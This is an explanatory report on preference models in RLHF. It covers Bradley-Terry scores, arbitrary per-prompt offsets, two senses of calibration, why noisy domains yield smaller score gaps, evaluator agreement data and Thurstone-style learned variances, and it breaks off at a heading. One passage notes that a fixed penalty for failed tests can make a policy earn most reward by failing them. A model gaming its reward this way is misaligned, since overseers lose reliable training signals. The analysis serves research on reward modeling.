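# Learned variance in preference models, and whether it can correct for domains that are hard to evaluate

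## What does a preference model's score measure?

A preference model is a machine-learning model that gives each response to a prompt a single number, or score, meant to reflect how good people would find it. It learns from comparisons in which a person, or an AI judge standing in for one, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Many papers call it a reward model because developers then train a language model by rewarding responses that score highly. The same preference model usually covers many domains, meaning classes of prompts that people judge in a similar way, such as arithmetic, legal advice or fiction. Some domains are much harder to judge than others. A sum is easy to check, but two careful readers may disagree about a short story or both miss an error in a contract.

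Most preference models don't account for how much evaluations of a response vary. Some proposals have the model also output a variance, which estimates this spread. One hope is that a learned variance could correct for mixing questions that are easy to judge with ones that are hard to judge. Whether it can depends on what the score measures, which is less than the quality of the response.

### From comparisons to a trained model

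Preference models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a preference model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that score higher.

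OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard early example. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts. They ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers and covered a mix of tasks, with 45.6% asking the model to generate text such as a story, 12.4% asking open questions, and 1.9% asking it to extract information. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The preference model was a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

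A preference dataset records little about each comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives the example of a user who asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another Cyril Ramaphosa, and the user preferred the second answer. The dataset holds the prompt, the two responses and the winner. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's RLHF course uses the example of choosing the better of two AI-written poems about an optimistic goldfish. The dataset would record that choice in the same form as the choice between the two presidents. Some interfaces ask labelers how strongly they prefer one response, but Lambert notes that nearly everyone reduces the answer to chosen and rejected before training. A label that records only the winner is called a hard label.

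RLHF is now only one part of how developers train a language model after pretraining. They also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. They use preference models where no such program exists, so much of that use is in domains that are hard to judge.

### Quality plus noise

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If the two responses have scores r1 and r2, then

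P(first preferred) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73%, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response).

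The formula looks arbitrary, but Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive it from a simple account of judging. Suppose each response has a fixed quality, q1 or q2. Whoever judges the pair perceives each quality with some random error, e1 or e2, and picks the response that seems better. The first response then wins when

q1 + e1 > q2 + e2, or equivalently when e2 − e1 < q1 − q2.

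So the probability of winning is the probability that the difference between two errors falls below the gap in quality. All that remains is to choose a distribution for the errors. If they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale s, their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the result is the Bradley-Terry formula with the noise written out:

P(first preferred) = sigmoid((q1 − q2) / s).

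If the errors are instead normal with standard deviation σ, their difference is also normal, with standard deviation √2·σ, and

P(first preferred) = Φ((q1 − q2) / (√2·σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is the equal-noise version of a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The two curves have much the same shape, and little here turns on the choice between them.

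This report calls the random errors evaluation noise. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each labeler is perfectly consistent, and the randomness comes from which labeler receives the pair. Assuming instead that a single labeler's judgments vary from day to day gives the same formula, so "noise" covers both carelessness and honest disagreement.

These formulas always divide quality by the size of the noise, and Sun and colleagues point out that the scores can absorb the noise constant. The Bradley-Terry score is therefore q/s, up to an additive constant, and its unit is the evaluators' noise. A gap of 1 means that two responses differ in quality by one noise scale, which for Gumbel errors is about 0.78 of a standard deviation. If every labeler's errors were half as large, every score gap in a newly fitted model would double, even though the quality of the responses had not changed.

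Both versions assume the same noise for every response, which makes them fixed-noise models. The next section covers what happens when the noise is unequal. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that common RLHF practice keeps only the score and drops the variation in evaluation.

A gap of 2 means the model predicts that the first response would win 88% of the time, but labelers typically see a given pair only once. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) stress in *ResponseRank* that a binary choice conveys the direction of a preference but not its strength. The model has to infer strength by pooling over pairs that the network treats as similar. If labelers chose the fuller explanation in nine out of ten similar pairs, the best-fitting gap for those pairs is about 2.2. The size of a gap therefore depends on which pairs the network treats as similar, as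 well as on the labels.

### The offset that comparisons leave open

If two responses to the same prompt have scores of 2 and 1, adding 100 to both leaves the gap at 1, so the predicted probability is still 73% and the training loss is unchanged. The amount added can also differ between prompts. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then r(x, y) + C(x) fits the comparisons exactly as well for any function C of the prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about the Bradley-Terry model, and it applies to the normal version too, since that also depends only on the difference between scores. More comparisons between responses to the same prompt would not help determine C(x), because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

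A real model's offsets may come from the network's starting weights, its architecture and the way it generalises from one prompt to another. Since the network shares its weights across prompts, the offsets are unlikely to be random. They may track quality to some degree, but the training objective doesn't require them to. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), Kutalev and Markoff, who trained preference models at SaluteDevices, warn that a very good response to one request may score 1 while a mediocre response to another scores 100.

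Developers often shift a preference model's scores to a convenient zero point, but this doesn't make the scores comparable across prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that, for InstructGPT, OpenAI added a constant so that responses written by labelers scored 0 on average. The same constant applies to every prompt, so the differences between prompts remain. Another convention, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) attributes to earlier work, makes the average score 0 on each prompt. This removes the arbitrary offset, but a score of 0 then means that a response is average for its prompt, whether the average response is excellent or useless.

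Comparing responses to different prompts would fix the offsets relative to each other. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons, but standard practice is to compare only responses to the same prompt.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

People call a preference model calibrated in two senses, and the free offset drives them apart.

In the more common sense, a preference model is calibrated if its predicted win probabilities match the observed ones. Among all the pairs for which the model predicts an 80% chance that the first response wins, the first response should win about 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *WildReward* (2026), which trains preference models on real conversations with users, reports an error of 2.76% on a benchmark of response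 pairs. It fitted a two-parameter curve from score gaps to probabilities on half of the benchmark and tested it on the other half, so the figure describes the adjusted probabilities, not the raw scores. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested existing preference models on choosing the best of four responses. Models with better leaderboard scores tended to be better calibrated, but the link differed notably between categories of prompt. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies the same idea to AI judges, using the share of human annotators who prefer each response as the judge's target.

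In the other sense, equal scores mean equal quality, even for responses to different prompts. Someone who reads a 3 as "good" without checking the prompt is assuming this.

A model can pass the first test perfectly and fail the second. Consider two models, each scoring a good and a poor response to an arithmetic question and to a request for a story:

| Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
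| Arithmetic, good | 3 | 3 |
| Arithmetic, poor | 1 | 1 |
| Story, good | 3 | 8 |
| Story, poor | 1 | 6 |

Both models predict that the good response wins 88% of the time on each prompt. If labelers do choose it 88% of the time, both models have a calibration error of zero. But only model B scores the poor story above the good piece of arithmetic. At most one of the models can have scores that mean the same thing on both prompts, and no test that only compares responses to the same prompt can show which one, if either.

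Scores can also be comparable across prompts but predict the wrong probabilities. For example, if comparable scores are all cubed, responses of equal quality still get equal scores and better ones still get higher scores, because cubing is an increasing function. But the gaps between scores change, which makes the predicted probabilities wrong.

### Which uses need comparable scores

Policy training, perhaps surprisingly, does not need the offsets to be right. The standard objective is the average score minus a KL penalty, which is a weight β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from their starting point. Lambert works through the solution. For a given prompt, one can rewrite the objective as a constant minus β times the divergence between the policy and a particular target distribution. A divergence is never negative and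 reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is the target itself:

π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π0 is the starting policy, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. The new probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). Adding C(x) to every score multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β), so the offset cancels. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that preference models that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy.

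The trained policy depends on the size of the gaps between scores, though not on the scores' zero point. Training multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp((r1 − r0)/β), where r1 and r0 are their scores. Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that would beat a reference response 99.9% and 99% of the time. With β = 1, training makes the first about ten times as likely relative to the second as it was before, though a human reader would see little difference between them. Doubling the scores on one prompt has the same effect as halving β for that prompt.

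Best-of-n sampling requires even less of the score. It draws n responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores within that prompt affects the result.

Free offsets can matter when a developer applies a threshold, such as blocking responses that score below 0 or passing a request on to a stronger model when the first answer scores poorly. Each offset shifts the scores of every response to a prompt, so the rule may sort prompts more than responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single Bradley-Terry score has no probabilistic meaning of its own, and that uses such as routing and safety gating need a further calibration step.

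The same problem arises when developers filter data. In rejection sampling, they generate several responses per prompt, keep the ones with high scores and train on those. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses each. Developers could keep the best response to each prompt or the five highest-scoring responses overall. The second method selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best score is 0.6. Adding 1 to all four scores for the fifth prompt would not change any comparison between its responses, but under the second method it would put all four in the top five and remove three of the other prompts from the training set.

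If a developer adds a bonus for passing an automatic test to a response's score, the offset still cancels, but the score's unit determines how much quality a passed test is worth. If failed responses receive a fixed value of −1 in place of a score, the offset matters as well. On a prompt where ordinary responses score about −5, the policy then gets the most reward by failing the test. Any curved transformation of the score is also sensitive to the offset. Wang and colleagues use one, so they first subtract a reference score specific to the prompt, such as the 85th percentile score estimated from 64 sampled responses.

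Batch-wide normalisation is common in reinforcement learning, where developers rescale the training signal across a batch of prompts to keep updates stable. Kutalev and Markoff found that training could still diverge suddenly when they rescaled scores by a moving average and standard deviation, and that normalising advantages within each batch worked much better. An advantage is how much better a response did than a second network predicted. Subtracting that prediction removes a prompt's offset to the extent that the network has learned it. Subtracting a batch-wide mean from raw scores leaves the offset in place, so every response to a prompt with a high offset looks better than average. Over many samples the offset doesn't push the policy in any particular direction, but with a few responses per prompt it adds noise to each update. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation applies the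 same divisor to every prompt, so the prompts with the widest score gaps still affect the policy most.

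## Why do easy and hard domains produce scores that cannot be compared?

Scores from different prompts can differ in both their zero point and their unit. The unit is the amount of noise in evaluators' judgments, so the same difference in quality produces a larger score gap in a domain that people judge consistently than in one they judge erratically.

### One quality gap, two score gaps

Suppose an easy domain and a hard one each have a pair of responses whose true quality differs by 1. The evaluators' errors are normal and independent, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 in the easy domain and 2 in the hard one. The better response wins with probability Φ(1 / (√2·σ)), which is about 92% in the easy domain and 64% in the hard one. Bradley-Terry converts a win rate p into a score gap of log(p / (1 − p)), the only gap that reproduces that rate.

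| | Easy domain | Hard domain |
|---|---|---|
| True quality gap | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 0.5 | 2 |
| Win rate of the better response | 92% | 64% |
| Learned score gap | 2.46 | 0.57 |
| Change in the policy's odds at β = 1 | × 11.7 | × 1.8 |

The noise differs by a factor of 4, and the score gaps differ by a factor of 4.3. The two factors would match exactly if the errors followed the Gumbel distribution that Bradley-Terry assumes.

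The last row is exp(score gap / β), the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one. A policy that starts out equally likely to give either response gives the better one 92% of the time after training in the easy domain and 64% in the hard one. In effect, the KL penalty is 4.3 times as heavy in the hard domain. Lowering β for both domains strengthens training, but the effect remains unequal. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 50 billion and 290. If the starting policy gives the better response one-thousandth as often as the worse one, training makes the better response far more common in the easy domain but still leaves it less common in the hard domain.

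Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimates of 92% and 64% more precise. The Bradley-Terry loss has no parameter for how noisy each domain is, so differences in noise show up as differences in the scores.

A network that learns to predict each domain's win rate correctly also learns mismatched scales, so a network that fitted the data less well could have more comparable scores. Suppose a network ignored the domain and fitted a single gap to an even mixture of easy and hard pairs. The average win rate is 78%, so the gap would be 1.26 in both domains and the scale would be the same. But the predicted win rates would be too low for the easy domain and too high for the hard one.

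Kutalev and Markoff warn that a score difference of 1000 on one request need not mean a stronger preference than a difference of 1 on another. They therefore object to using the difference to measure preference strength in direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without reinforcement learning.

### Other reasons for a small or large gap

A small score gap doesn't prove that a domain is noisy, because the responses may be close in quality. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and a quality gap of 0.25, the better response also wins 64% of the time.

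This ambiguity appears in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA released. Annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Ratings clustered around −2 and 2 on general, science and coding prompts, but around 0 on multilingual prompts. This difference fits at least two explanations. One is that a different company supplied the multilingual annotators, who may have tended to hedge. Another is that the multilingual prompts were simpler, so the models' answers differed less.

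Judging criteria also differ between domains. Kutalev and Markoff found that training on a general preference dataset improved their language model much more on some types of task than on others, so they divided the dataset and wrote separate criteria for each type. In chat, the better response was the more empathetic and interesting one, and it didn't have to be truthful. For open questions, truthfulness came first. In HelpSteer3-Preference, coding annotators were told to consider comments and coding style, and multilingual annotators were told to penalise answers in the wrong language. Almost everyone can apply the wrong-language rule in the same way, so it should produce lopsided win rates and large score gaps. Those gaps don't show that answering in the wrong language is a proportionally worse fault than giving a story a dull plot.

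The number of labels also affects the scores. If the easy domain has only ten comparisons between the two responses, the better one has a 44% chance of winning all ten. When it does, no finite gap fits best, because a larger gap always makes ten wins more probable. The learned gap then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores, and hardly at all on evaluation noise. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained the same small language model separately on several preference datasets and compared the resulting scores on the same harmlessness data. The scores differed in both average and spread. They also point out that mixing datasets weights each by its share of the samples, which shifts the combined model towards the largest dataset.

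Even the way developers combine several evaluators' votes changes the scale, though the quality of the responses stays the same. If they take the majority of three votes on each pair, the win rates in the two-domain example rise to 98% and 70%, and the score gaps rise to about 4.0 and 0.86. If they instead keep only the pairs on which all three evaluators agree, both gaps are triple their original size.

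### How often evaluators agree

Real data can show whether domains differ as much as they do in the example. If the better response wins with probability p, two independent evaluators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². In the example, that is 86% for the easy domain and 54% for the hard one.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison, because the same pool of 16 experts did the same kind of judging on every topic. Three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. The paper reports their agreement as a kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

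| Topic | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 |
| Science and technology | 0.476 |
| Daily life | 0.371 |
| Arts | 0.348 |
| All topics | 0.428 |

The topics fall in the expected order, but the spread is modest. The overall kappa corresponds to 71.4% raw agreement, and the same conversion gives about 75% for law and about 67% for the arts. If every pair within a topic had the same win rate, those figures would imply win rates of roughly 85% and 80%, and score gaps of 1.8 and 1.4. The ratio of the gaps is 1.3, much smaller than the 4.3 in the worked example. However, these are broad topics within a single kind of task, and a preference model for a general assistant covers a much wider range.

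The question evaluators are asked may affect how often they agree more than the topic does. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts compared finished pieces of work from their own occupations. They typically spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time. *MKA* (2026) also covers professional tasks and uses GDPval's measure of agreement, but its raters decided whether a piece of work passed or failed specific criteria. They agreed 99.8% of the time. The tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the tasks alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

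At the other extreme, researchers comparing AI-written research ideas for *Ideation Arena* (2026) agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, close to the rate for the hard domain in the example. But the benchmark counts a tie as half a vote for each side, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.60, suggesting much more consensus than the percentage does. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, cite agreement of about 63% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which many researchers use to train preference models.

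Some published agreement scores are high because much of the disagreement was removed before they were calculated. In HelpSteer3-Preference, weighted kappa is between 0.894 and 0.897 for general, science and coding prompts, and 0.857 for multilingual ones. For each pair, NVIDIA kept the three annotations that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept the contested pairs and reports agreement of 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, and 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons. Near-identical scores after filtering are therefore weak evidence that coding is as easy to judge as science.

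Agreement figures also combine several kinds of variation. Zhang and colleagues examined contested pairs by hand and found that most of the disagreement came from taste or different readings of an unclear prompt. In MultiPref, differences over length played a part in 38% of the contested pairs and errors in the responses in 14%. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 44% and 24%. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers to scientific questions, asked experts to judge some pairs again after at least two weeks. Their preferences were stable, so their disagreements with each other seem to reflect lasting differences between people more than carelessness. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that annotators who can't follow a piece of code, or who miss one false statement among many, may fall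 back on writing style. If they all do, they agree because they make the same systematic error.

Two findings in *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) fit the simple noise model badly. The two experts who judged each MultiPref pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time, with ties allowed. Jha also compared the experts' majority label with that of ordinary crowdworkers. If disagreement were just noise around a quality gap, it should shrink when one response comes from a much better model, but the two groups' labels differed on 48.1% of pairs from closely matched models and 51.4% of pairs from widely separated ones. This may be because a model's overall quality is a poor guide to the quality of a single answer, or because much of the disagreement concerns tastes that better models don't satisfy more consistently.

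Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref and measured how strongly they favoured one response in held-out pairs. A fixed-noise model should favour one response less strongly when annotators disagree. The model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response an average win probability of 79% on pairs where annotators agreed and 80% on pairs where they disagreed. Training on every individual label lowered both figures, to 67% and 66%, but left them almost equal.

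The network probably couldn't recognise contested pairs from their text, so it gave them the gap typical of similar pairs. A network can more easily recognise that a prompt asks for a poem than predict that people will disagree over two particular poems, so the result doesn't rule out mismatched scales between domains. But the factor of 4.3 assumes a network that fits each domain's win rate exactly, and a real one may fit much less closely.

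### How accurate preference models are

Another way to compare domains is to test how often preference models pick the right answer. In the *RewardBench 2* benchmark (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a model must pick one good response out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. The table shows results in five of the benchmark's six domains (the sixth uses a different measure) for the preference model that came top overall in the 2025 paper and for a general language model acting as a judge.

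| Domain | What is wrong with the bad responses | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | They answer a slightly altered prompt | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Safety | They fail a rubric on when to comply | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Factuality | They contain factual errors, some made on request | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Mathematics | They contain models' natural mistakes | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Precise instructions | They break a rule that a program can check | 66.3% | 61.9% |

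Accuracy in the table depends on more than evaluation noise, so it cannot be used to rank domains by how noisy they are. Both models did worst on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", but a few lines of code can check these perfectly, so the low accuracy reflects the models' weakness. The ranking also depends on the model, since mathematics was the easiest domain for Gemini and the second hardest for Skywork-Reward. The procedure for producing bad responses varies too, so the 98.4% for focus partly reflects how easy it is to spot an answer to a different prompt.

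*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) paired right and wrong answers that the same language model had given to questions with known solutions. The preference model with the best average picked the right answer 79% of the time on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 59% of the time on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, where guessing gives 50%. Noise in evaluators' judgments can't explain the difference, because an answer key determines which answer is right.

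In creative writing, preference models can score poorly even when the labels are reliable. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested preference models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, chosen so that neither text had an obvious error or a large advantage in length. At least two of three trained annotators had to prefer the same text. Four preference models of the usual kind, which output only a score, averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing. A model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8% on the English pairs. That would be impossible if the labels were mostly noise, so the usual models were missing something that people reliably notice.

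Scores on the same benchmark vary widely between genres, with one model scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-play. I would not rely much on these figures, because nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests a very small sample. The English results for two of the four models are also identical in all but one genre, which may be a copying error.

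Average accuracy can also hide a bias. When Kutalev and Markoff tested their preference model on pairs of summaries from their own language model, it picked the better summary 72% of the time when that summary was longer and 34% of the time when it was shorter.

### When noise changes the order

So far, we have assumed that every response to a prompt has the same noise. But a plain, short answer may be easier to judge than an ambitious one, and Zhang and colleagues found that people often disagree about length, which suggests that such differences are common. Differences in noise between responses to the same prompt can do more than stretch or shrink the gaps between their scores.

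Consider three responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Average quality | Standard deviation of noise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 |

B has the highest average quality, but evaluations of it vary widely. When two responses have different noise, one beats the other with probability Φ(difference in average quality / √(σ1² + σ2²)). B beats A with probability Φ(0.2 / 3.01), or 53%, and beats C with probability Φ(1.2 / 3.01), or 65%. A beats C 99% of the time. If evaluators compare every pair equally often, A's average win rate is 73% (the average of 47% and 99%) and B's is 59% (the average of 53% and 65%).

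Bradley-Terry ranks A first, with best-fitting scores of 1.77 for A, 1.33 for B and 0 for C. These scores imply that A beats B 61% of the time, but B actually wins 53% of their comparisons. No three scores can reproduce all three win rates, and in the best fit A's near-certain wins over C outweigh its slight disadvantage against B.

Noise pulls win rates towards 50%, which hurts a response that would otherwise win and helps one that would otherwise lose. If we replace C with a much stronger response D (average quality 3, with the same small noise as A) and lower B's average to 0.9, B becomes worse than A. A almost never beats D, but B beats it 24% of the time. B's average win rate is now 36% and A's is 26%, so Bradley-Terry ranks B above A. The error now helps B instead of hurting it, because D is stronger than C.

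### What the scores follow

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what a Bradley-Terry model learns when there is hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but is missing from the preference model's input. Hidden context may be the evaluator's identity, the criterion the evaluator used or a random error of judgment, so evaluation noise is a special case. These theorems concern ordinary scores, but the paper also proposes learning a distribution for each response.

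Their central result is that the scores put responses in order of their average win rate against all the responses in the set. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that usually awards candidates points for their place on each ballot. The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each score is zero, which for response a gives

λ·r(a) + Σ sigmoid(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a preferred to c).

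Both sums run over every response c in the set, the comparison of a with itself counts as one half on both sides, and λ is the weight of a small penalty on large scores. The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with a higher total win rate on the right must have a higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, scores that can take any value, and evaluators who compare all pairs equally often. Real datasets often contain only two responses per prompt, so a preference model approximates these conditions only by pooling data from similar prompts and responses. An uneven choice of pairs can also change the ranking. If evaluators compared only A and B in the example above, B would come first.

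A second theorem shows that if the errors for all the responses are independent draws from the same distribution, the scores follow the order of expected quality, except for some unusual distributions. Intuitively, the win rate then depends only on the quality gap, so a response with higher expected quality has a better chance against every opponent. In the two-domain example, Bradley-Terry therefore ranks the responses correctly within each domain, however noisy the hard one is.

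Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, without that condition, the learned order can be wrong even when most evaluators prefer the response with higher expected quality in every pair. This happens in the A, B and C example, where most evaluators prefer B to A, B to C and A to C, in line with the responses' average qualities.

They also ran a small simulation with alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. An alternative below 0.8 was worth its own number. One above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a coin flip hidden from the preference model. Every alternative's expected value was therefore its own number, so the one at 1 was best. But the learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than expected value, and the Borda count ranks the alternative at 1 level with the one at 0.45.

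This is because a comparison records which alternative won but not by how much. When the coin flip favours the alternative at 1, that alternative is worth 2, but it earns no more for beating everything by a wide margin than it would for beating everything narrowly. The Borda count in effect replaces each evaluation with its rank among the alternatives and averages the ranks, which limits the influence of very high and very low evaluations. This can be an advantage because it stops a few people with extreme views from dominating the result.

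Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method that receives only comparisons can always rank options correctly by expected quality, even with unlimited data. In their example, a college admissions chatbot might mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are wealthier students who find the information a slight nuisance and lose 1 unit of utility each, while the other 20% are poorer students who benefit from it. If the poorer students gain 1 unit each, leaving the grant out is better on average. If they gain 10 each, mentioning it is better. Either way, 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the two situations produce identical data. A method can choose between them only with further information or by assuming something about how evaluations vary.

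Noise that all the responses in a domain share changes the scale of their scores, which makes policy training weaker or stronger there than in other domains. The responses stay in the right order, so best-of-n still picks the best one. Noise specific to one response can change the order, and then both best-of-n and policy training can favour a response of lower expected quality.

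## How is a variance learned alongside the score?

A fixed-noise model cannot represent a response like B in the last section, whose evaluations vary ten times as much as those of its rivals. The usual remedy is to have the model output a standard deviation as well as a score for each response, and to fit both to the same comparisons. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), had already given every item its own spread as well as its own quality, and the equal-noise model described earlier is the simplest version of his law.

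### Thurstone's unequal dispersions

Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. He assumed that the excellence an observer perceives in a specimen fluctuates around a typical value from one occasion to the next. He called the standard deviation of these fluctuations the specimen's discriminal dispersion, which is large when the specimen is ambiguous.

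If two specimens have typical values S1 and S2, dispersions σ1 and σ2, and errors with correlation ρ, the law amounts to

P(first preferred) = Φ((S1 − S2) / √(σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2)).

The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors, so it depends on their correlation. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens, and the shared part of the error then cancels. If a fine specimen instead makes its neighbour look worse than usual, the errors are negatively correlated and the denominator grows.

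In this general form, every pair could have its own correlation, so each observed win rate would add a new unknown. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, also describes the general model as having too many parameters. Thurstone dealt with this by setting out five cases, which mostly add assumptions from one to the next.

| Case | Assumption |
|---|---|
| I | A single observer judges each pair many times, and the correlation is the same for every pair |
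| II | A group of judges can replace the single observer, if their perceptions of each specimen follow a normal distribution |
| III | The errors are uncorrelated |
| IV | The dispersions differ only moderately, which allows a simpler linear formula |
| V | All the dispersions are equal |

Thurstone's Case V is the fixed-noise model with normal errors. Preference models with a learned variance generally use his Case III, in which each item has a value and a dispersion. Setting one item's value to zero and its dispersion to one leaves 2n − 2 unknowns for n items. Thurstone pointed out that four items are the minimum, since they give six pairs and six unknowns. A prompt with only two responses gives one win rate for two unknowns, so a preference model needs data from other prompts to learn anything about the dispersions.

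In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, from the same year, Thurstone showed why the dispersions matter. Suppose several hundred judges compare three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, with dispersions of 1, 1.5 and 2.25 units. If B is better than A by 1 unit and C is better than B by 1.5 units, 71% of the judges prefer B to A and 71% prefer C to B, even though the second difference in quality is 1.5 times as large. Thurstone thought that experimenters could probably assume equal dispersions for lifted weights, which all look alike, but hardly for English compositions.

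Thurstone later tried to estimate the dispersions from data. For *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932), 250 Chicago high-school students saw every pair from a list of 13 nationalities and races and marked which group they would rather associate with. Thurstone converted each win rate into the z for which Φ(z) equals that rate. A large dispersion moves a group's win rates towards 50%, which brings its z values closer together, so he estimated larger dispersions for groups whose z values varied less.

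Allowing unequal dispersions cut the average error in the predicted proportions from 3.55 to 2.49 percentage points. The group with the largest estimated dispersion was the one the equal-dispersion model had fitted worst. Part of the improvement may come from fitting twelve more parameters to the same 78 proportions. Thurstone also warned that the errors in his individual estimates were "undoubtedly large".

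### A network with two outputs

Thurstone could estimate a dispersion for each of 13 items because 250 people had judged every pair. A preference model has to estimate the dispersion for responses that nobody has judged. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a way to do this as part of distributional preference learning, their name for methods that give each response a distribution of possible scores. In their simulation, a hidden coin flip affects only some alternatives. They note that this could represent a mixture of items that are easy to judge and items whose evaluations vary widely.

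A mean-and-variance model has two outputs in its final layer, where an ordinary preference model has one. The first is the mean, m, which serves as the score. The second gives the standard deviation, s, usually as its logarithm, so that exponentiating it always gives a positive number. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added the second output by changing a setting in a standard library, and report that none of the functions they modified needed more than ten lines of new code.

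The network processes each response separately, so a response's s does not depend on its opponent. But the network also receives the prompt, so it can learn to give every short story a large s and every arithmetic answer a small one. The only training signal for s is which response won each comparison, so the prompts don't need to be labeled by difficulty.

If the first response wins, the loss is

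−log Φ((m1 − m2) / √(s1² + s2²)).

This is the negative log of the win probability in Thurstone's Case III. Holding every s at the same constant turns it back into a fixed-noise model.

The second output can correct the kind of ranking error described in the last section. For responses A, B and C, means of 1, 1.2 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.3, 3 and 0.3 reproduce all three win rates, which no set of three Bradley-Terry scores could do. Other values fit equally well, but all of them rank B above A, because B wins 53% of its comparisons with A and the model predicts a win rate above 50% only for the response with the higher mean. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone never determine the means and standard deviations uniquely, a problem discussed in the next section.

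The loss also inherits the assumption that the two responses' errors are uncorrelated. Suppose both responses have the same true standard deviation, but half of the error variance is shared, perhaps because labelers misread the prompt and misjudge both responses in the same way. The shared half cancels in the comparison, so a model with the correct means would match the observed win rate only if its standard deviations were 0.71 times the true ones.

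### One training step

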